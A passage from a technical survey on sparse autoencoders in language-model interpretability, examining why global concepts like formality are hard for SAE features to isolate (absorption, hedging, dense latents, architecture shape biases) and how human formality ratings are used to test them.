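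This argument depends on formality ranking below the cut-off nearly everywhere. Raising $k$ to 3 solves the problem in the example, because the code then keeps all three parts. But a real representation has many more parts, and $k$ would have to be at least formality's rank among them. A wider dictionary allows another solution with the same number of active features. One feature could stand for "children" in formal text, combining 1.0 of word identity with 0.3 of formality, and a second for "children" in informal text. A top-2 code could then reconstruct everything, but formality would be spread across thousands of word-specific features, and no single feature would represent it.

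### Why word identity often comes first

The proportions in the example are invented, but word identity does seem to dominate token representations in real models. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared the representation of the last token in each of 38,000 prompts with the representations of single tokens without any context. In every model and layer they tested, some context-free token was a very close match, and the prompt's own last token was often nearly the closest. Such representations can still encode other information. In the example above, the whole representation has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with its word-identity part, and a probe can still read formality perfectly.

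The effect on SAEs is large. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training data as well as the representations, because some short sequences are over a million times more frequent than others, so an SAE gains a lot by memorising the frequent ones. In larger SAEs, each feature responded to fewer distinct tokens, as we would expect if extra width goes into word-specific features. A minority of features responded to none of 212,000 common short sequences, and these seemed to track more of the meaning.

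Networks' representations may also have a more general bias towards properties that are simple to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 binary digits: an easy one, the value of a single digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and a linear classifier on the last hidden layer read out both. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). An SAE reduces its reconstruction error by capturing variance, so one that had room for only one of the two properties would keep the easy one.

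Part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard properties comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. The rest seems to come from the number of non-equivalent ways to compute the hard property. A large network can mix several of them, which spreads the variance over more directions. The network still used the hard property despite its low variance. Pushing the representation along that property's direction flipped the network's answer about it without changing its answer about the easy property, and this took a smaller push than flipping the easy property's answer did.

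Networks do not always devote little variance to global properties. A property's complexity is distinct from how much of the input it depends on, and some networks in the 2024 experiments devoted more variance to properties that depend on more of the input. In transformers trained to classify strings of nested brackets, the maximum depth of nesting, which depends on the whole string, accounted for the most variance in the encoders. In some image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the networks learned shape last. This order reversed when the images contained three objects and the task changed.

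In those experiments, properties with many possible values also took up more variance near a network's output than properties with few, and this result may matter more for formality. In sentences from an artificial grammar, for instance, the identity of the subject noun took up far more variance than whether it was singular or plural. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, while formality has only a handful of distinguishable levels. If the result carries over, formality will tend to be a small part of the representation even in a model that tracks it well.

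### When a behaviour is spread over many directions

So far formality has had a single direction. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analysed a behaviour that has many. They were interested in step-by-step reasoning, which usually comes with stock words such as "wait" but can otherwise take countless forms. In their model, the representation of a reasoning text is

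$$x = c\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the stock word, or cue, and $c$ is its size. The vector $g$ stands for everything else that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, with independent Gaussian components along $n$ further directions, all orthogonal to one another and to $v_1$, and its average squared length is 1.

They give the SAE the best possible dictionary, with one feature for the cue and one for each of the $n$ other directions. Without a sparsity penalty, the code would reconstruct $x$ exactly. With an L1 penalty $\lambda$, the cue's activation is $\max(c - \lambda/2,\, 0)$. The activations of the other features, written $a_{\text{rest}}$, satisfy

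$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_{\text{rest}} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

The left side is the recovered energy, the average squared length of what the code retains of $b\,g$. The bound holds because each of the $n$ components has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$, and the penalty removes any component smaller than $\lambda/2$. The number $u$ is the ratio of this cut-off to the typical size. As $n$ grows, the same total energy is divided among more components, and soon almost none of them exceeds the cut-off.

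The table below shows the results for $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, which give a cut-off of 0.1. The last column gives the exact expectation under the Gaussian distribution because the bound is rather loose.

| Directions $n$ | Typical size of a component | $u$ | Upper bound on recovered energy | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.050 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

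Under the same penalty, a cue of size 1 keeps an activation of 0.9, and so 81% of its energy. The cue and the rest of the behaviour started with equal energy, but with 900 directions the code retains almost nothing except the cue. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for top-k codes. With ten active features and 900 directions, at most 19% of the distributed energy survives.

If formality worked like this, an SAE would have a feature for "Dear Sir or Madam" and lose the many other ways a text can be formal. A researcher looking for features that separate formal from informal texts would then find the salutation feature and might well label it "formality". Ma and colleagues use the theorem to motivate testing such labels. None of the supposed reasoning features they put through their full set of tests passed.

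In the theorem, sparsity suppresses variation spread thinly over many directions, not global concepts as such. If a network encoded formality along one strong direction, formality would survive, as the cue does.

The theorem also conflicts somewhat with the assumption that a linear probe can read the concept. In the model, $g$ averages to zero and is positive as often as it is negative along any direction, so a linear probe could learn little from it about whether a text contains reasoning. A concept that a probe reads well has a consistent direction, which an SAE could use too. Suppose formality consists of 100 habits, each adding 0.1 along its own direction, and each formal text shows a different half of them. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty removes every habit separately. But a single feature pointing along the sum of all 100 directions would have an activation of 0.4 on every formal text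 and would be worth including in the dictionary. The theorem excludes this feature because it fixes the dictionary in advance.

The dictionary already covers every direction, so missing features can't explain the suppression. A wider dictionary would help only if some combinations of components recurred often enough to justify their own features, and in the Gaussian model none do. Looser sparsity recovers the energy, and with 400 directions, halving $\lambda$ raises the bound from 5% to 48%. But the code would then spread that energy over many weakly active features, so it still wouldn't isolate the concept.

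### Absorption: when a specific feature replaces a general one

Sparsity can also damage a feature for a concept that lies on one strong direction. This happens when another concept implies it, as "dalmatian" implies "animal". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption.

Let $f_A$ and $f_D$ be orthogonal unit vectors for "animal" and "dalmatian". Suppose 20% of representations contain only $f_A$, because they concern some other animal, 5% contain $f_A + f_D$, and the rest contain neither. An easily interpretable SAE would activate the animal feature on all of the 25% and the dalmatian feature on the 5%, so every dalmatian would require two active features.

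The SAE can activate one fewer feature on dalmatians by adding the animal direction to what the dalmatian feature contributes to the reconstruction and no longer firing the animal feature on them. The animal feature then becomes an "animal except dalmatians" feature, and the dalmatian feature also encodes the information that a dalmatian is an animal.

To prove that training favours this, Chanin and colleagues let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measure the degree of absorption. The two activations are

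$$a_A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_A - \delta f_D)\cdot x\big), \qquad a_D = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_D \cdot x),$$

and the decoder's directions for the two features are $f_A$ and $f_D + \delta f_A$. There are two cases to check:

- If $x = f_A$, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $f_A$.
- If $x = f_A + f_D$, the activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta) f_A + f_D + \delta f_A$, which equals $f_A + f_D$.

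The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one value over another. The average sum of activations is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta),$$

which falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The loss therefore falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, as long as dalmatians occur at all. One detail of the proof is generous to absorption, because it lets the decoder's direction for dalmatians grow longer than 1. Many SAEs fix that length. The dalmatian feature must then have an activation of about 1.41 under full absorption, and the saving shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.03, but it doesn't vanish.

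Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature seemed to detect words that begin with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A feature for "short" fired instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the direction a probe had found for "begins with s", but it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature normally did, which compensated for the weak alignment. Switching off the "short" feature severely impaired the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Switching it off did not have much effect if they removed the probe's direction from it beforehand, so the model had been using the "begins with s" component that the feature had absorbed.

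Absorption can affect formality if some kinds of formal text have their own features. If an SAE has features for legal notices, academic abstracts and business letters, each of these features could supply the formality direction, and the general formality feature would fire only on formal texts that no specific feature covers. If specific features covered every formal text, the general feature would never need to fire. The network would still encode formality at every token, and the SAE would still reconstruct it.

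The proof assumes that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Surface cues for formality are less reliable, so absorption is weaker. In one simulation, where the general concept accompanied the specific one only 95% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of the usual 1.00 when both were present. Absorption was also incomplete when the strength of the general concept varied. The general feature fired weakly in most cases where both concepts were present, and did not fire when the general concept was at the low end of its range. A formality feature with this problem would fire too weakly on legal notices, even if it never missed them entirely.

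A wider dictionary makes absorption worse because it contains more specific features that can fire in place of a general one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and its measured rate rose with both width and sparsity. Loosening sparsity reduces absorption but tends to trade precision for recall. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

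General categories don't always lose, however. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study the opposite outcome, which they also call absorption, in which a feature for "fruit" replaces features for apples, bananas and pears. In their model, each kind of fruit is the sum of a shared direction and a residual of size $\alpha$ that is its own, and $m$ kinds are present in the same representation. The penalty is a fixed charge $\lambda$ for each active feature. Using a feature for each kind costs $\lambda m$ and leaves no error. Using only the fruit feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 m$. The fruit feature is at least as cheap when

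$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 m}{m-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two kinds of fruit and 0.375 for three. A single kind has no threshold, because one specific feature incurs the same penalty as the general one and leaves no error. The comparison omits dictionaries that mix specific and general features, which some SAEs trained on data from this model learned. Still, it suggests that sparsity favors the general category only when several of its members share a representation. A token-level SAE encodes one token's representation at a time, and a text is rarely both a legal notice and an academic abstract.

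### Splitting and hedging

Widening an SAE often replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, in one Gemma-2-2B SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and words that begin with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a probe on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

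Splitting does less harm than absorption, because the pieces together still cover the concept. If formality split into legal, academic and business varieties, a set of three features could isolate it, but a hundred features, each tied to a topic, would be too many to count as isolating it. Splitting requires a concept with distinguishable varieties and a dictionary large enough to represent them separately, so extra width encourages it. It was also more frequent in sparser SAEs, which suggests that less sparsity would reduce it.

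*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE that is too narrow has a different problem. When a concept has no feature of its own, parts of it leak into the features of correlated concepts. The paper's simplest case is an SAE with one feature and two concepts, the second of which occurs only with the first. Suppose 30% of representations contain $f_1$ alone and 10% contain $f_1 + f_2$. A feature that points exactly along $f_1$ misses $f_2$ whenever it occurs, for an average error of 0.10. Tilting the feature towards $f_2$, so that it contains 0.30 of $f_2$ for each unit of $f_1$, makes the reconstruction slightly worse when $f_1$ occurs alone and considerably better when both occur. The average error falls to 0.07, so training favours the tilted feature.

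An SAE without a formality feature would do the same with surface cues. Its feature for "gotta" would contain some informality, and its feature for "cannot" would contain some formality. Each would still look like a feature for one word, so the leaked information about formality would be hard to notice.

The reconstruction term causes hedging, so the sparsity penalty has limited effect on it. In simulations where two concepts were only loosely correlated, a strong L1 penalty kept the feature from mixing the two. The penalty made no difference when one concept implied the other or when the two tended to exclude each other. Extra width reduces hedging. Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to SAEs of different widths, continued training and measured how far the old features shifted along the new ones. The shift shrank sharply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 features, but it never reached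 zero.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no single width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from small subsets of their features, reduce absorption but increase hedging, because each small subset behaves like a narrow SAE.

### Features that are active most of the time

Sparse coding limits how many features are active at once, so it works best for properties that are usually absent. A feature for the word "dalmatian" is inactive on nearly all tokens, whereas one for formality would be active throughout every formal text, perhaps on half of all tokens. In a top-k SAE, the formality feature would take up one of the $k$ places on every token of those texts.

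Under an L1 penalty, a frequent property has another drawback because the decoder's offset $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ can supply the property's average amount, so a dedicated feature can only improve on that average. The SAE adds this offset to every reconstruction, and the penalty doesn't apply to it. Chanin and colleagues found that the offset behaves like a feature that is always on. When they trained a one-feature SAE on two independent concepts, the feature learned the first, and the offset contained the second at a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs that contained that concept.

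Suppose formality has size $s$ and is present in a share $p$ of tokens, independently of everything else. Minimising the loss over both the offset and the feature's activation shows that the feature stays silent unless

$$\lambda < 2s(1-p).$$

With $s = 0.3$, the SAE keeps a feature for a very rare property up to a penalty of almost 0.6, but it drops the feature for a property present in half of all tokens at 0.3. If 90% of tokens are formal, the formula gives only 0.06 for a formality feature, but the SAE can instead put formality into the offset and use a feature for the informal minority, which it keeps up to 0.54. The worst case is therefore an even split between formal and informal text, where the feature withstands only half the penalty that a very rare one does.

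This disadvantage depends on the property being both frequent and fairly weak. A wider dictionary doesn't change how frequent the property is. Looser sparsity directly reduces the disadvantage. A strong enough property keeps its feature despite being frequent, so we should expect SAEs to have some features active very often.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies dense features, meaning SAE features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had suspected that these were accidents of training and had tried to remove them with extra penalties. Sun and colleagues took the directions of the dense features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, erased those directions from the model's representations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Erasing the directions of an equal number of sparser features didn't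 have this effect, so the density seems to come from the model's own representations.

Most of the densest features came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent both directions along a line. A graded property like formality could therefore appear as one feature for the formal end and another for the informal end. Sun and colleagues identified dense features for a token's position in the text, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and that token's first letter, among others. None of their classes was register or style, but they left more than half of the dense features unexplained.

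A global feature might go unrecognised because what it tracks changes from text to text, as one of their classes suggests. Some pairs in the middle layers stayed active over long stretches of text and switched when the subject changed. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with these features pushed the model's continuation towards the matching subject in the current text. When a language model judged the continuations against examples from the same text, it found at most about 5% of them unclear, compared with between 53% and 80% when the examples came from other texts. Reading such a feature's strongest activations from many texts would therefore probably not reveal what it tracks.

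## Experiments on data whose concepts are known in advance

The arguments about sparsity assumed that a network represents its concepts in particular ways, such as one direction for each. Researchers can test such arguments on data whose concepts they already know. They generate points from known clusters or curves, or take labeled images and texts, and train an autoencoder without the labels. Then they check whether its features match the concepts. If no feature matches a concept, they at least know that the data contained it.

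### Which concepts a feature can match

Zhang and colleagues, who treat concepts as sets of examples, distinguish three degrees of success. A feature detects a concept if it fires on every member, whatever else it fires on. It separates the concept if it also doesn't fire on any non-member in the data. It approximates the concept if the region where it fires closely matches the concept, even where there is no data. For example, a feature that fires on every text detects formality but doesn't separate it. A feature that fires on all the formal emails in a collection and none of the informal ones separates formality there, but it might not approximate formality, because it might also fire on computer code, which the collection doesn't contain.

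A feature in a ReLU SAE fires when a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation exceeds a threshold. The inputs that activate it therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is a straight line if the data are two-dimensional. Let $C$ be the members of a concept and $D$ the non-members. The convex hull of a set, written $\mathrm{Conv}$, is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU feature can separate the concept if and only if

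$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing,$$

where the bar adds any missing edge points. If a line has all the members on one side and all the non-members on the other, then each hull also stays on its own side, so the hulls can't meet. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet, we can find the closest pair of points between them and draw the separating line halfway between the two.

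This can fail, for example, when one cluster of dots lies at the centre of a circle and seven more lie around the rim. A straight line can separate any one rim cluster from the rest, but no line can isolate the central cluster, because the other seven surround it and at least one of them always falls on the same side of the line.

Several features can succeed where one fails, if we count the concept as present only when all of them fire. Three lines can form a triangle around the central cluster, although each line alone leaves some of the rim clusters on the wrong side. For a group of ReLU features, the condition weakens to

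$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing,$$

so the hull of the members must not contain any non-members. The region where all the features fire has no dents or holes, so if it contains the members it also contains their hull. A ring-shaped concept with another cluster in the middle therefore defeats any number of features.

Suppose texts lie along a line from informal to formal. A single feature can separate the formal texts from the rest. Separating the neutral texts takes two features, one to exclude each end. But no group of ReLU features can separate the texts that are either strongly formal or strongly informal, because the convex hull of the two ends includes everything between them.

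A group of ReLU features can approximate a concept as closely as we like only if the concept is convex, apart from parts too small to matter. For a smooth convex region in $r$ dimensions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error with $m$ features is at most a constant times $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Halving this bound takes twice as many features in three dimensions and about 180 times as many in sixteen.

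### What trained SAEs found

The theorems concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with 16 features on eight clusters in the plane, each with 10,000 points, and kept the best of ten runs. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single feature in one ReLU SAE had an F1 score of 0.405. A feature that fired on the whole cluster and about three others would score the same. One that fired on everything would score 0.22. Requiring seven features to fire together raised the score to 0.887. In a top-k SAE, the score rose from 0.441 with one feature to 0.958 with three.

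A concept can be easy to separate even when an SAE needs several features to capture it. One feature could separate a cluster at the edge perfectly, and in some SAEs one did. But in the ReLU SAE above, the best single feature for that cluster scored only 0.475, and three features together scored 0.996. That SAE hadn't learned a well-placed boundary. It was also barely sparse, since an average point activated nine of its 16 features.

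Top-k SAEs have more flexible boundaries because a feature fires only if its score is among the $k$ highest. Suppose three features have scores of $1$, $2+x$ and $2-x$ for a text at position $x$ on the formality line, and $k = 2$. The first feature fires at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$, where one of the other scores is zero, but not at $x = 0$, where both are higher than its own. It therefore responds to text that is either very formal or very informal, which no group of ReLU features could separate from the text in between. The feature's score is the same everywhere, so its own weights don't explain this behaviour.

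Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests on labelled images and texts. The images came from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes of photograph, and the texts were sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled with one to five stars. In both cases the SAEs learned from an existing network's representations. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best using several features, but for 12 of the 15 the best score overall came from a single top-k feature. More features did not always help, because in the sparsest SAEs different features tended to cover different parts of a concept, so few members activated all of them and recall fell.

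Five ReLU features raised F1 for the tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768 in one comparison. For one-star sentences, three features raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. The labels may explain part of this low score. A star rating is a global concept, but each sentence received the rating of its whole review. For example, "We sat by the window" is labeled one-star if it comes from a one-star review, though neither a reader nor an SAE could infer that rating from the sentence alone.

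The image results give a clearer example of concepts that a network encodes but an SAE doesn't isolate. A linear classifier trained on the original Imagenette representations reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best groups of SAE features reached 0.897 for top-k and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from the labels and was scored on its own training data.

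An SAE's features can also partly match a concept that was absent from its training data. When the training data included tench images, a single top-k feature matched them with an F1 of 0.98. Zhang and colleagues then left these images out of SAE training, and the best combination of features learned from the other nine classes still reached 0.80. If this holds for formality, a group of features that matches it fairly well would not show that the SAE had learned formality itself.

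### Each architecture favours certain shapes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE architecture assumes something about how concepts are arranged, because its encoder limits the shape of the region in which a feature can fire. An SAE will miss concepts that don't fit the assumption. The researchers compared four architectures, including JumpReLU, in which a feature fires only if its score exceeds a learned threshold, and SpaDE, their own design.

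| Architecture | Where a feature fires | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary can separate |
| Top-k | in wedges that widen away from the origin | those that differ in direction and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a learned point | those that lie far apart |

In Hindupur and colleagues' first test, clusters in the plane lay at different distances from the origin, and no straight line could separate the inner ones from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features matched an outer cluster perfectly but never exceeded an F1 of about 0.5 on an inner one. Top-k features were mediocre on both. The low scores on the inner cluster agree with those Zhang and colleagues found for single features on a surrounded cluster, but Hindupur and colleagues did not test whether groups of features would do better.

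In the second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space spread out along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, respectively. A top-k SAE uses the same number of features, $k$, for every input, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. With $k = 32$, it could reconstruct the first three clusters well but not the last two. The other architectures used more features on the higher-dimensional clusters.

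SpaDE replaces the weighted sum with the input's distances from a set of learned points, called prototypes. It converts these distances into weights that add up to one, most of them exactly zero. In the first test, its best features scored 1.0 on both the inner and the outer clusters. Its features also matched Imagenette classes best, in a test that used representations from a different image network.

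These tests used concepts that exclude one another, so every point belonged to exactly one cluster. Formality occurs together with other concepts, since a formal text also has a topic and a language. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, prove that prototypes represent such combinations poorly. If a representation is the sum of a formality part and a topic part, every prototype near the data includes a particular topic, so none represents formality alone. Covering every combination of five formality levels and 100 topics would take 500 prototypes, whereas 105 features that add together could be enough. SpaDE's success on separate clusters is therefore weak evidence that it would find formality.

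### Graded concepts: captured whole or cut into pieces

Many concepts come in degrees. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, sentences of the form "Today it's 75 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different numbers. The model's representations lay along a smooth curve in order of temperature. Its representations of the days of the week formed a circle, and those of years formed a helix. The model also uses some of these shapes, which the researchers call manifolds. When they moved a representation along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly.

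An SAE can represent such a curve in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small fixed group of features reconstructs every value of the concept, with activations that change gradually along the curve. The group has at most one feature for each dimension the shape occupies, so at most two for a circle. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, so one might fire for freezing weather, another for mild weather and a third for heat. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many features with overlapping ranges fire together and no small group reconstructs the whole curve.

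They also prove conditions under which capture should happen. Suppose $k$ features in the dictionary span exactly the $k$ dimensions of the concept, and the SAE reconstructs the concept accurately. An ideal encoder will then use only those features, as long as every pair of features in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a two-dimensional concept. This condition is hard to meet in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, because a single pair of near-duplicates violates it. Real encoders may also fall short of the ideal one.

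To see which of these happens in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, placed in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the shapes. They trained top-k SAEs with 512 features on two million data points, varying $k$ from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the shapes best near $k = 4$. They shattered them at lower values and diluted them at higher ones.

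They then trained SAEs of five architectures on Llama's representations, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. For each concept, they added the most useful features to a group one at a time and measured how much of the concept's variance the group explained. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the group had more features than the concept had dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. For example, some features for years fired on years with a particular last digit, while others covered a decade. A person could work out the year from several of these features together, but no single feature represents it.

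### What this implies for formality

Bhalla and colleagues include formality among their concepts. They treat it as a line and use 1,000 texts from an earlier study of formality ratings. Formality depends on the whole text, and they read it from the representation of the last token. Temperature is a local concept, since a single number determines it in "Today it's 75 degrees". Their main result is an average over concepts, so it doesn't show whether SAEs handle formality better or worse than temperature.

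If an SAE splits formality into several features that each cover part of the range, the usual F1 score will not show it. Suppose texts are spread evenly over ten levels of formality and people call the top five formal. A feature that fires on exactly two of those five levels has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4. Its F1 is 0.57, lower than the 0.67 of a feature that fires on every text. A search for the highest-scoring feature could therefore reject every feature that accurately tracks part of the formality range.

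A group's score depends on how we combine its features. Zhang and colleagues require every feature in the group to fire, so a group whose features cover separate ranges would score zero because they never fire together. If one firing feature is enough, as in the bird-attribute tests by Klotz and colleagues, three features could cover the top five levels and score 1. Researchers using different rules could reach opposite conclusions about the same SAE.

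Kialy and colleagues found one slang feature with high precision and low recall and others with low precision and high recall, which fits this explanation. But feature absorption can also produce a precise feature with low recall, so we can't tell from F1 scores alone which explanation is right.

A graded concept that has been split across several features may still be recoverable. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which features tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other, then looked for groups with strong links of either kind. In an SAE for Llama, this recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracked the uncertainty of scientific measurements. Grouping features by direction worked much less well, since features for opposite ends of a range need not point in similar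 directions. They regard grouping by firing patterns as a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the links.

### A property of the whole system: magnetization and energy

The statistical model in that search is the Ising model, which physicists devised to study magnets. It can also generate data with known global properties. It consists of a grid of spins, each pointing up ($+1$) or down ($-1$), in which neighbours tend to align. Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, trained ordinary autoencoders, without a sparsity penalty, on grids of 16 by 16 spins. They followed two properties of the whole grid:

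$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i, \qquad E = -\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} s_i s_j .$$

Magnetization, $M$, is the average spin. Energy, $E$, is low when neighbours agree. If all 256 spins point up, $M = 1$ and $E = -512$. If the left half points up and the right half down, $M = 0$, but $E$ rises only to $-448$ because neighbours disagree just along the boundaries. In a random grid, $M$ and $E$ are both close to zero. Both properties are global. An autoencoder can reproduce $M$ with a uniform grey image, but to reproduce $E$ it must draw the boundaries between patches.

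Weinmann and Klopotek trained 972 autoencoders with different depths, widths, learning rates and code lengths. The loss was the squared error per spin, with the spins rescaled to 0 and 1. An autoencoder that always outputs the average of the dataset has a loss of about 0.25, and one that outputs each grid's own average has a loss of about 0.1. The loss of successful autoencoders first fell to about 0.1, so they learned magnetization before anything else. They later resolved patches, first large ones and then smaller ones, and began to reproduce the energy.

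This fits the argument that a single code for a whole text would store the text's formality before any individual word, because storing the average spin as one number improves the reconstruction of all 256 spins at once.

The shallower models with a code of eight numbers learned the grid's overall average first, but their errors in it began to grow again as the fine detail improved. The codes had been arranged in order of magnetization, and this order weakened at the same time. The effect mostly disappeared with longer codes, which suggests that the short code had too little room for both the average and the fine detail. A model can therefore become less accurate on a global property as it learns local detail, even without a sparsity penalty.

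Energy was harder to learn. With a code of eight numbers, the reconstructions had energies between $-512$ and $-350$, while the original grids ranged from $-512$ to 0. For a while, the codes also seemed to be ordered by energy, but this was because magnetization and energy are correlated in the data. This order disappeared once the models began to draw boundaries.

The deepest models, with 16 layers on each side of the code, often learned neither property. At moderate and fast learning rates many stalled, and the worst gave the same output for every grid. But Weinmann and Klopotek left out the standard techniques for stabilising deep networks, such as normalisation and skip connections, so this failure may not occur in modern language models, which use both.

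### From known concepts to language models

Knowing the true concepts lets us distinguish a concept that no feature could match from one that training failed to match. In a second dataset from Zhang and colleagues, 12 clusters partly overlapped, so no set of flat boundaries could classify every point correctly. Boundaries they built by hand had an error of 1.4%, compared with 2.4% for those of the best trained ReLU SAE. The overlap accounts for the 1.4%, and what the SAE learned accounts for the additional percentage point. For formality in a language model, we can measure only the SAE's error, because nobody knows the lowest achievable error.

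Knowing the concepts in advance also helps researchers catch a convincing misinterpretation. In the same dataset, the groups of features that fired on inner clusters also covered 92–95% of the neighbouring clusters further out, while the groups that fired on outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. A researcher who saw only these activations might conclude that the outer concepts were special cases of the inner ones. Zhang and colleagues knew that the data contained no such hierarchy and that the asymmetry came from the placement of the boundaries.

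There is still a large gap between clusters and language models. Hindupur and colleagues narrowed it by training small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, in which every word has a known part of speech. These categories occupied different numbers of dimensions, and ReLU and JumpReLU features matched some parts of speech much better than others, as the theory predicts. But a part of speech belongs to a single word, so these results are evidence only about local concepts.

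Most of these experiments also made the concepts similar in size or frequency. Bhalla and colleagues rescaled their 48 shapes to the same average size so that none would dominate the reconstruction, Hindupur and colleagues gave their five clusters similar variances, and Zhang and colleagues gave each cluster the same number of points. This isolates the effect of a concept's shape, but it removes the disadvantage that the theory of sparsity predicts for formality, which is probably a small part of each token's representation. An SAE could therefore pass these tests and still leave out a weak global concept.

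To predict what an SAE will do with formality, we would need to know how much of the representation formality takes up, whether it lies on a line or a curve, and how much it overlaps with topic. We have to estimate these from texts that people have rated for formality, because we can't get them from a generator as we could for the spins.

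## Tests against human labels, with formality as the main case

Nobody can generate English prose with a known amount of formality, so researchers ask people to rate how formal texts are and test probes and SAE features against those ratings. The ratings are fairly reliable for some kinds of text and poor for others. A simple count of word types also reproduces part of the ratings, which makes success on these tests harder to interpret.

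### How people rate formality

Linguists don't agree on a definition of formality. Some define it by the social situation, such as how well the writer and reader know each other, and others by features like slang and bad grammar. Pavlick and Tetreault (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, assumed that everyone has their own definition and checked whether people's ratings agree anyway. They used about 11,000 sentences from four genres, each with five ratings from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal).

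The table gives two measures of agreement. The intraclass correlation estimates how reliable the average of the five ratings is. Weighted kappa compares one rater with the average of the other four and penalises large disagreements most. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Genre | Average rating | Standard deviation | Intraclass correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
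| Professional emails | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Yahoo Answers | −0.7 | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Blogs | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| News | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Agreement falls as the spread of the ratings falls, partly because when most sentences are about equally formal, small differences between raters are large relative to that spread. The low agreement for news therefore doesn't show that people are worse at judging formality in news.

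Noise in the human scores limits how well a probe can do. A probe's correlation with the scores can't be expected to exceed the square root of their reliability. That limit is about 0.89 for Yahoo Answers and 0.62 for news, so a probe that reached 0.5 on news sentences would be doing rather well.

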